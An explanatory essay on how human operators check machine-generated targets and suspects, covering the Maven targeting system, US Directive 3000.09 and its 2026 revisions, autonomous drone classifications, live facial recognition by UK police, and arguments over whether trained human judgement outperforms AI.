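# Human Judgement as a Safeguard in Military and Police Use of AI and Drones

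## What human operators do when machines find targets and suspects

Armed forces and police increasingly use software to search sensor data for targets and suspects, such as a tank in a satellite image or a wanted man in a crowd. The software puts forward a candidate, and one or more people decide what to do about it. Officials usually present that human decision as the safeguard. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who wrote during the 2026 war with Iran that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. British Transport Police's *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) similarly promises that officers at railway stations will not act on a computer alert alone.

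### From sensor data to a strike

The Maven Smart System, which US forces use to find targets and plan strikes, is the best-documented military case. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, and its main contractor is the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, programs that recognise objects in images, search live drone and satellite video and put a yellow box around each possible target. An analyst then accepts or rejects the label. This is the first point at which a person can refuse a target, and refusing disrupts little because nobody has yet committed a weapon.

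A 2020 exercise at a US Army base in North Carolina had few steps. According to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers agreed that it was a tank, and a message went to a rocket launcher.

In a real strike, military staff take further steps between labelling a target and launching a weapon. Huntley, who advised strike teams as a US Navy lawyer between 2006 and 2016, describes these steps in *Airstrikes, Civilian Casualties, and the Role of JAGs in the Targeting Process* (2022). The staff must first establish to a reasonable certainty that the object serves a military purpose, or that the person belongs to the enemy force. Specialists choose a weapon and an aim point, and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the likely harm to civilians and nearby buildings. The estimation method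 does not account for civilians who wander into the area unexpectedly or for secondary explosions. A military lawyer questions the evidence and advises on whether the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain.

Any of these people can object, but only the commander can stop the strike. Huntley states that the lawyer has no veto and that the final decision is the commander's alone.

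If the commander approves, Maven can rank the aircraft or launchers within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user orders the strike in the same program and watches the result on the sensor feeds. In 2026, Palantir representatives told the defence publisher Janes that parts of this process can run automatically, with the software connecting the sensor to the weapon after a person approves the target. When the process runs this way, that approval is also the last planned opportunity to refuse the strike. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet.

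How carefully anyone can use these opportunities depends on the kind of strike. Staffs vet planned strikes over weeks or months, but they handle unplanned targets in hours or minutes, with whatever intelligence they have. Huntley notes that most US targeting over the previous twenty years was unplanned. When troops call for a strike in self-defence, there is often no formal collateral-damage estimate.

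### From a camera to a conversation in the street

Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for. The software turns each face into a numerical template and compares it with the templates on the watchlist. Each comparison yields a similarity score, and a score above a preset threshold triggers an alert, according to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*. London's Metropolitan Police ran the system at King's Cross station for about five hours on 15 April 2026 with a watchlist of 17,798 entries, according to the force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). The threshold was 0.64. The cameras captured an estimated 26,343 faces, and the system produced eight alerts.

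After an alert, a trained operator judges whether the two images show the same person and advises an engagement officer nearby. Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration enforcement at ports, gives the engagement officer the final decision even when the operator favours a stop, and forbids automatic stops after an alert. The officer can refuse at each of three decisions, which material published by the UK Parliament lists in order: whether the alert is reasonable, whether to approach the person, and what action, if any, to take after that.

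Seven of the eight alerts at King's Cross led to arrests. The Metropolitan Police recorded the eighth as a confirmed false alert, which College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines as one where officers engage the person and then establish that it is someone else. The officers had therefore accepted a wrong match on the screen before they discovered the mistake. A correct match may not lead to an arrest. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes officers in Victoria who approached a man after an alert, questioned him briefly and let him go. The police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant.

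Retrospective facial recognition searches a database for matches to a stored image, perhaps from a security camera or a witness's phone. According to a Metropolitan Police policy document, the software returns a ranked list of possible matches with their scores. A trained user decides whether any of them is viable and whether to pass it to the investigating officer. The user may be able to take longer over the decision because no one is walking away in the meantime.

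### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military technology use three phrases for the human role, which The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, defines in a discussion of the war in Ukraine. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves each action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without anyone's approval or supervision.

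*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a US Department of Defense directive, classifies weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they select and engage targets themselves, although an operator can step in and end the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

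Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates "human in the loop" with the Pentagon's term "semi-autonomous", and "human on the loop" with "operator-supervised". That leaves "human out of the loop" for autonomous weapons that nobody supervises. Ukraine's Octopus, an interceptor that destroys incoming drones without a separate approval for each one, is an on-the-loop system. Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that reportedly finds, selects and hits targets without an operator.

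The match is loose because of the words "specific groups of targets". A weapon is still semi-autonomous if an operator approves one formation of enemy tanks and leaves the weapon to attack the tanks in it. Approving a model of tank wherever it turns up would be too broad. Just Security describes a case between the two, in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the original approval still covers a search for each tank separately.

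A weapon's class also depends on how it is used, so the hardware alone is not enough to identify it. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission without help. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that when the drone has found a possible target, the operator must still decide whether to attack or abort. Under that procedure, the same drone is semi-autonomous. If a force sent it out with no approval step and no supervisor, it would be an autonomous weapon with a human out of the loop. Outsiders may struggle to tell which procedure a force used. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones engaging retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator, and some analysts concluded that the drones had been fully autonomous.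 The manufacturer disputes that conclusion.

### Software that recommends

Maven is a decision-support system, not a weapon. Such systems recommend or rank options for a person to accept or reject. Live facial recognition and Ukraine's Avengers platform are also decision-support systems. According to The Cipher Brief, Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week for people to validate. The Pentagon classifies weapons by whether the weapon or the operator selects the target. Those classes do not apply to decision-support software because, formally, a person always selects the target.

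A commander in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* distinguishes AI that supports the steps leading to a strike from AI that controls them. In practice, the two can be hard to separate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of a military decision-support system, including gathering data, generating insights and automating steps that carry out a decision. If the operator approves whatever appears on the screen, a semi-autonomous weapon firing at software-generated targets behaves much like an autonomous one.

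### Following and rejecting the machine

How people treat a machine's recommendation is as important as whether they receive one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe two ways people get this wrong. The first is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when an analyst confirms a yellow box around a farm lorry. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when an officer stops watching the crowd and misses a wanted man whom the software also missed. The second is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that there is good reason to follow.

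| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine is right** | Right target struck, or right person stopped | Real target or wanted person gets away; possible algorithm aversion |
| **Machine is wrong** | Wrong target struck, or wrong person stopped; possible automation bias | Person prevents the mistake |

The word "possible" matters because someone who follows a highly reliable system, with no sign that anything is amiss, and turns out to be wrong has been unlucky and not necessarily biased. The standard is calibrated reliance, which means following a machine as far as its accuracy in the situation warrants and no further. Kahn and colleagues rightly add that reliance should also depend on the importance of the task. Accepting alerts that are correct seven times in eight might be tolerable when a mistake delays a stranger by a few minutes, but it would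 be indefensible as a rule for air strikes.

The table also shows how a human check can do harm. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations and 5 are wrong. A reviewer catches 3 of the 5 but also rejects 4 of the 95 good ones, which leaves 6 errors, one more than without the reviewer. In general, if the machine errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly rejects a share *r* of its correct advice, review reduces the number of errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *r*. As the machine improves, *e* shrinks and the same reviewer is less likely to reduce the number of errors. But some errors are worse than others. If a wrongful strike is counted as ten times worse than a missed target, this reviewer is still worth keeping, because the total harm falls from the equivalent of 50 missed targets to 24.

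### What an operator needs

A competent operator is skilled at the task itself and knows how the machine fails. Huntley's account is mostly about skill at the task. He asked analysts how recently they had collected their material and what connected the person to the enemy, and he wanted specific facts in reply. The Home Office requires engagement officers to understand what can distort a match. The College of Policing's examples include dim light, glare, a head covering and a downturned face. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers working with Maven also noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and took the problem to its developers.

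It includes knowing what an accuracy figure refers to. The false alert rate at King's Cross was 0.004%, which sounds as if an alert is practically never wrong. But that is one mistake among all 26,343 faces. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that are wrong, and that day it was one in eight. (Most of the force's deployments in 2026 recorded no false alerts, so the day was worse than usual.)

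Operators can't act as a safeguard if they lack the time, the information or the authority to refuse. Probasco reports that US Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If a targeting team of twenty split these evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision and no time for anything else. Operators can also lack information even when they have plenty of data. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the system went from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it incorporated large language models, the technology behind chatbots. She also said that the ability to cross-check is eroding as the process speeds up. A military lawyer may have had hours to study the evidence and be sure that a strike is unlawful, yet lack the authority to stop it, whereas an engagement officer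 who doubts a match can let the person walk past.

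## What military rules require of commanders and operators

International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, obliges anyone who plans an attack to distinguish soldiers from civilians, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. No treaty specifies how much of this work a person, rather than a machine, must do, so governments have written their own policies. The best known is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and reissued in 2023. It defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and sets out what designers, testers, commanders and operators must do.

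### Judgement, testing and training

The directive's main requirement is that designers build both kinds of weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate". The omission is deliberate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US lawmakers. The US government argued in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and every kind of fighting. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), a commentary published at the West Point military academy, gives an example: a defensive system that shoots down drones may need less human input in the moment than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city.

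The Congressional Research Service describes judgement in this sense as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which does not require steering it by hand. Suppose a commander launches a drone over a stretch of sea where, according to intelligence, only enemy warships are sailing, and the drone picks its own targets. The commander's decisions about where, when and why to use the drone may be enough to satisfy the directive, even though nobody approves the attack on any particular ship.

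So the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023) noted that the reissued version grew from 15 pages to 24 without forbidding any weapon. Officials have sometimes described it differently. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not occur in the directive, and four of its pages explain how to get approval for weapons that can work without a human operator.

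Because the standard is so loose, a lot depends on testing and training. Forces must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes to its software. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive also requires designers to reduce unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that nobody meant to hit, to "acceptable levels" while keeping the weapon able to achieve its mission, but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

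The armed services must also train operators and certify that they have done so. They must review the training periodically, so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes with it. The screen and controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, and must show the state of the system and how to switch functions on and off. These requirements cover much of what a competent operator needs to know, but the directive doesn't mention automation bias, and it sets no number of training hours, no pass mark and no test of whether an operator notices when the machine is wrong. A service could therefore certify an operator who knows the manual thoroughly but approves everything the machine proposes.

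### Senior review and its exemptions

Before the Pentagon can develop an autonomous weapon, three senior officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the design leaves room for human judgement, that it accounts for risks to people and things other than the target, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. A second review takes place before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must then verify that tests have demonstrated the weapon's performance, that adequate training exists, and that someone will monitor the weapon for changes that could make it fail.

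The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to act as autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment;
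- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming it.

Senior officials are left to review mainly autonomous weapons that attack rather than defend, target people, or operate unsupervised. It is sensible to concentrate scrutiny on these. The first exemption is the easiest to stretch because it depends on how the department intends to use a weapon, not on what the weapon can do. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, could skip the review if the department planned to use it only with an operator approving each target. The directive tries to close this gap by forbidding commanders to use or modify a weapon in a way that needs senior approval until they have it. An approved weapon also needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially.

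The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The public knows much less about how the senior review has been used. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the review, seven years after the directive created it. In January 2023, an official declined to tell campaigners whether that had changed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon gave the outlet a similar answer later that year. Perhaps every weapon so far has fallen under an exemption, or perhaps the reviews were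 secret. Outsiders can't tell, so they can't judge whether the review has ever stopped a weapon.

There is slightly more evidence on the Pentagon's general rules for AI, which the directive also applies to weapons. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach these principles had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, if the people building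 a system don't know whether anyone will monitor it, its operators may not learn when its accuracy has dropped.

The directive also excludes any system that is not a weapon. A program such as Maven can therefore propose thousands of targets without the senior review, as long as the Pentagon classes it as decision support. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the department should treat the software that links sensors to weapons as a weapon system. That would bring the rules closer to the stage where much target selection now happens, but officials would also have to review software that changes far more often than a missile does.

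### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces decide what to strike. It did not announce the change, but Bloomberg News obtained the document and reported on it in June. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and predicts a move to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them (human on the loop). The chapter adds that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems".

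The doctrine describes a possible future and does not authorise any particular weapon. It warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for obeying the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, so the statement doesn't contradict the doctrine. But the assurance depends on which decisions count as critical, and the department could change its practice without amending Directive 3000.09.

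The directive was already due for revision. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and for AI that is reliable and controllable. It holds commanders accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. A person on the loop could satisfy that definition without approving any individual strike. The memorandum does not mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it does not require the Pentagon to keep or drop that phrase.

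Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon in a letter how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to put reliability first, although he thought Congress should codify the human role in decisions to use force. A Senate defence bill pending at the time would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks unless people exercised appropriate levels of judgement, but it also did not define those levels.

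The 90 days ended on 3 September. In early December 2026, the 2023 version still seemed to be the latest public text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued an update without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. US law requires it to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, so some lawmakers may know more than the public. Preparations for using more autonomous systems have continued. The Pentagon wants its new Autonomous Warfare Command to start work by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

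Earlier in the year, the AI company Anthropic had tried to get a stricter rule through its contract with the Pentagon. According to the news agency AP, it wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. Directive 3000.09 contains no such requirement, which helps explain why the company wanted one in writing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the military be able to use the technology in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. President Trump then tried to stop federal agencies from using the company's model, Claude, and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in response. The June memorandum, by contrast, directed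 agencies to ensure that no company could block or disable an AI system on which US forces depend.

### Judgement, involvement or control

Other governments and campaigners describe the human role in different words. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in its 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. A person might supervise the weapon in real time or set limits on its operation beforehand. The policy is firmer than the American directive because it rules out weapons without such involvement, while the directive requires only that a weapon's design allow for human judgement. In practice, the two could permit much the same weapons. Neither requires a person to approve each attack, and British ministers have since argued for loosening the British policy.

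Campaigners and many states want "meaningful human control" over weapons. This usually means that the people using a weapon should understand how it will behave, know enough about the target and its surroundings to foresee the effects, and be able to intervene. Supporters would also limit the kinds of target, the area and the duration of an attack. The coalition Stop Killer Robots told delegates in Geneva that meaningful responsibility is possible only where people have meaningful control (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). If a commander could not have foreseen what a weapon would attack, it is hard to hold the commander responsible for the result.

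More than 70 states supported a binding standard of this kind at UN talks in March 2026, according to the Lieber Institute. Some preferred the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". It argued that existing law already requires human judgement where it matters, that people remain accountable in any case, and that a fixed threshold would restrict forces whose enemies follow no such limits.

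The American objection to a single threshold has some force, because a ship's crew under attack by dozens of missiles cannot study each one. But "good faith" mainly tests what the commander was thinking. Everyone involved can act in good faith without knowing that the software has mistaken a bus for a troop carrier. A requirement of "control" at least addresses whether someone could have noticed the mistake and stopped the attack.

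However, the word "control" alone leaves much undefined. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the experts' references to control only on the understanding that they created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control over a weapon. Just Security considers "meaningful human control" as ambiguous as the American phrase.

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US State Department issued in November 2023, calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand what it can and cannot do, can make judgements that fit the context, and are less prone to automation bias. Addressing automation bias goes beyond Directive 3000.09, because an operator may understand a system's limits and still accept its advice out of habit. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed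 the declaration. It is not legally binding, and it does not specify how to train against automation bias or how to check whether the training has worked.

### What the UN conference agreed

Binding rules would probably have to come from a treaty. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but exempts military ones. The main forum for a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

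The members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. On 21 November the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument.

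The conference left open whether the instrument will be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the experts will recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol to the convention. States have yet to agree on what the instrument will require of a human operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate treaty negotiations. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Some observers would move the matter out of the convention to a forum where one country could not block the others. That might produce a stronger text, but the countries that build most of these weapons would be free to ignore it.

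### The scattered tanks

These standards diverge when a commander approves a drone swarm attack on a tank formation based on a twenty-minute-old sighting and the tanks have since scattered. It is then unclear what the commander approved.

One answer is that the commander approved an attack on those tanks, wherever they have gone. A tank arguably still belongs to its formation after driving into a wood. But the drones would have to recognise those particular tanks. If they can recognise only the model, they will attack any tank of that model they find, which makes the swarm an autonomous weapon.

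The size of the search area adds to the difficulty. A tank driving cross-country at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Under the directive, homing missiles that find their target after launch count as semi-autonomous if the procedures for using them make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker switches on. Drones that arrive over a formation in the open could pass a similar test, but drones that search 314 square kilometres probably could not, unless the force knew that no other tanks were there.

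The commander had also assessed the surroundings. Staff may have estimated the likely civilian harm from attacking a column in open country, but one of the tanks is now parked beside a farmhouse, and nobody has weighed the danger to the people inside. This is the more serious problem, because even perfect recognition of the tanks would not solve it.

What the directive requires next depends on the limits the commander set. If the order was to attack these tanks within two kilometres of a crossroads for the next half hour, the drones would have to leave alone any tank beyond that distance. If they can no longer attack within the commander's intentions, they must break off or get further input. With a working radio link, an operator could look at the new images, consider the farmhouse and select each tank again, and the swarm would remain semi-autonomous. If the enemy has jammed the link, the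 drones must give up the attack. Commanders will not like that, because one of the main military attractions of autonomous weapons is that they can fight without communications.

The Pentagon could instead put the swarm through senior review as an autonomous weapon. If officials approved it for this use, the commander could release it over the area to find and attack targets on its own. Human judgement would then consist of choosing the area, the time and the type of target. A commander who allowed the same attack without that approval would breach the directive, even if every tank destroyed came from the original formation.

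The British standard would probably accept a search within limits that a person had set beforehand. Most advocates of meaningful human control would want someone to look again before the drones attacked. The American wording in Geneva might require only that the commander had honestly and carefully concluded that only enemy tanks were in the area. Just Security notes that if the drones then attacked unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible.

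Much of the uncertainty would disappear if the approval stated which vehicles it covered, where and until when it applied, and what the drones should do if the tanks dispersed. Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to stay within the commander's intentions but does not require the commander to write those intentions down.

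## The case for relying on trained human judgement

American, British and UN rules are all based on the assumption that a person's judgement is worth having. People defend that assumption with two claims, which they often conflate. The first is that trained people make fewer or less serious mistakes than machines, at least in the confusion of a battle or a street. The second is that, as a matter of principle, a person must decide whether to kill or arrest someone, even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Evidence could refute the first claim but not the second, though it can show what is lost by following that principle.

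The legal scholar Heller (2023) divides critiques of autonomous weapons along similar lines. Some critics hold that only someone who can suffer and risk sacrifice may decide to kill. Others predict that machines will never be able to obey the law of war, because they lack human understanding and compassion. Heller objects that both groups imagine an idealised soldier who sees accurately and reasons well. A fair comparison would use real soldiers and police officers, who are often tired, frightened and badly informed.

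### Situations that no training data covers

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from past examples, but soldiers and police keep facing situations with no close precedent. Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, writes in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. A figure at a window might be hanging out washing or preparing to fire. Soldiers work out which it is from behaviour, setting and social cues. Police officers do something similar when they decide whether a man shouting in the street is drunk, dangerous or ill.

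Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse a sensor. He thinks close combat on the ground is different, and that more data and computing power won't change this, because AI computes rather than judges.

The claim that machines cannot judge can mean two things. If judging means inferring what people intend from their surroundings, researchers could test the claim by showing the same thousand scenes to trained soldiers and to a machine and counting the mistakes each makes. If judging means understanding why the answer matters, machines may never do it, but that doesn't tell us whether soldiers or machines would shoot fewer children.

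Statistical rules predict better than experts when a problem has a small set of possible outcomes and data that a machine can read. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) discusses a century of evidence for this, beginning with studies of parole in the 1920s. Deciding whether two photographs show the same face is a fairly good example of such a problem. The finding does not extend to deciding what a child by the road is doing, because the possibilities are open-ended and the decisive fact may be something that no sensor recorded.

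Research on bail decisions suggests when human judgement can add to an algorithm's. According to The Jerusalem Post, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that the average judge made systematic prediction mistakes for 24% of defendants, in an analysis that took account of race and whether the charge was a felony. He argues that replacing people with an algorithm involves a trade-off, because people make mistakes with information the algorithm also has but may hold useful information it lacks. A soldier on a street may have heard shots or spoken to a shopkeeper that morning. An analyst who sees only the video that the software has already searched has no such advantage. The argument that people understand the context is therefore much stronger for those at the scene than for those at screens, who are often the ones approving a machine's targets.

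People can also struggle more than machines with unfamiliar problems. In an experiment in autumn 2025, the US Air Force gave military personnel and AI tools planning problems such as rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting ship. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, against 48% of people's plans. People took about 19 minutes. The Air Force's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, puts the machines' time at under a minute.

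The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training. People and machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and under pressure the people forgot or misremembered parts of it.

The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' performance. The 97% figure comes from the best of several tools, whose developers had reworked the briefing into a form it could use. The experiment covered only one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that a force could carry out. The briefing also supplied the important facts, which officers on the street have to find for themselves. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that people will do better whenever a situation is new.

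It should also make people cautious about saying what machines can never do. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* described the software's accuracy in an earlier round of the same series as level with people's. The tasks differed, so the two results don't measure a trend, but AI capabilities keep growing, and a list of things that only people can judge may soon be out of date. A more durable claim is that better software cannot recover a fact that nobody gave it, though this supports relying on human judgement only when the person has that fact.

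### Cheaper prediction and more valuable judgement

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, accept that machines will predict well but argue that AI will make people more important in war. They divide a decision into four parts: data, prediction, judgement and action. For example, Maven might mark a vehicle on a drone video. The video is the data. Prediction fills in missing information, such as the probability that the vehicle is a rocket launcher and not a farm lorry. Judgement determines how much each outcome matters, such as how bad it would be to hit the lorry compared with letting the launcher escape. The action is to strike or hold fire.

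Prediction alone can't determine whether to strike. Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a launcher, *G* the gain from destroying a launcher, and *L* the loss from destroying a lorry. If holding fire counts as zero, striking is better on average only when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which means *p* must be greater than *L* / (*G* + *L*). Someone who considers destroying a lorry ten times as bad as destroying a launcher is good needs to be about 91% sure before striking. Someone who considers it a hundred times as bad needs to be about 99% sure. If the software gives a probability of 95%, the first person strikes and the second holds fire, although they agree on every fact. According to War on the Rocks, a decision-maker who makes this trade-off places a value on both life and a military objective.

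Goldfarb and Lindsay's economic point is that when something becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it. Cheaper bread sells more butter. As predictions become cheaper, armed forces will make more of them, and someone has to decide what each one is worth. An earlier essay, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how hard it is to specify what one wants:

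| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People have the advantage: strategy, command |

In war, tasks shift towards the right-hand column because the enemy hides, lies and changes tactics. If software learns to solve one problem, a capable enemy will create a different one. An enemy may also put civilians near military equipment, which makes the judgement harder even when the prediction is correct.

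But Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning also supports automation. If someone can specify the judgement in advance, one decision can govern thousands of actions. A general could fix the value of *L* relative to *G* on Monday and let machines apply it all week. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity*, a formal economic model that Goldfarb helped to develop, likewise finds that in complex environments, how better prediction affects the importance of judgement depends heavily on whether it makes automated decisions possible. So the argument shows that someone's judgement will matter, but that person might be the officer who writes the rules rather than an operator who approves each strike.

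Defenders of the operator can answer that no general could list every circumstance in advance. Whether to strike a lorry depends on whether it is beside a clinic or in a field, and on whether ceasefire talks are under way. Goldfarb and Lindsay compare this with medicine, where two patients with diabetes may need different treatment. This is a good reply for complicated strikes in towns but a weak one for shooting down missiles over open water.

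Forces that need more human judgement won't necessarily have it. If a force uses AI predictions to produce more targets, each operator has less time to consider each one. Goldfarb and Lindsay want junior personnel who can assess the data behind a prediction, understand local politics and reprogram a system when something unforeseen happens, but few armies have many such people.

The 2020 essay assigned planning to people and machines together, but AI tools have since become much better at it. Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), relies less on what machines can do. It argues that AI works well where stable institutions keep a task orderly, and poorly in conflict because conflict is uncertain and complex. This argument holds up better as software improves. But surprises confuse people too, so it needs evidence that trained people adapt faster than the software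 does, or than engineers can update it.

### When the machine is deceived or broken

Every system eventually fails, and an enemy will try to make it fail sooner by jamming signals or feeding the software false data. Defenders of human judgement say that only people who can do the task themselves can carry on when this happens. An infantry officer whose map software fails can still read a paper map. If a police camera loses its connection, a constable who has studied the watchlist can still look for the people on it.

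However, jamming can just as easily cut off the human operator. Sparrow (2007) concedes in *Killer Robots*, a philosophical paper opposing autonomous weapons, that the link between a weapon and a remote supervisor is an obvious weak point. This is one reason forces in Ukraine have wanted drones that can finish an attack alone. The argument therefore favours competent people who are physically present or have another way to act. They must also stay in practice, which is difficult when a machine does the task every day.

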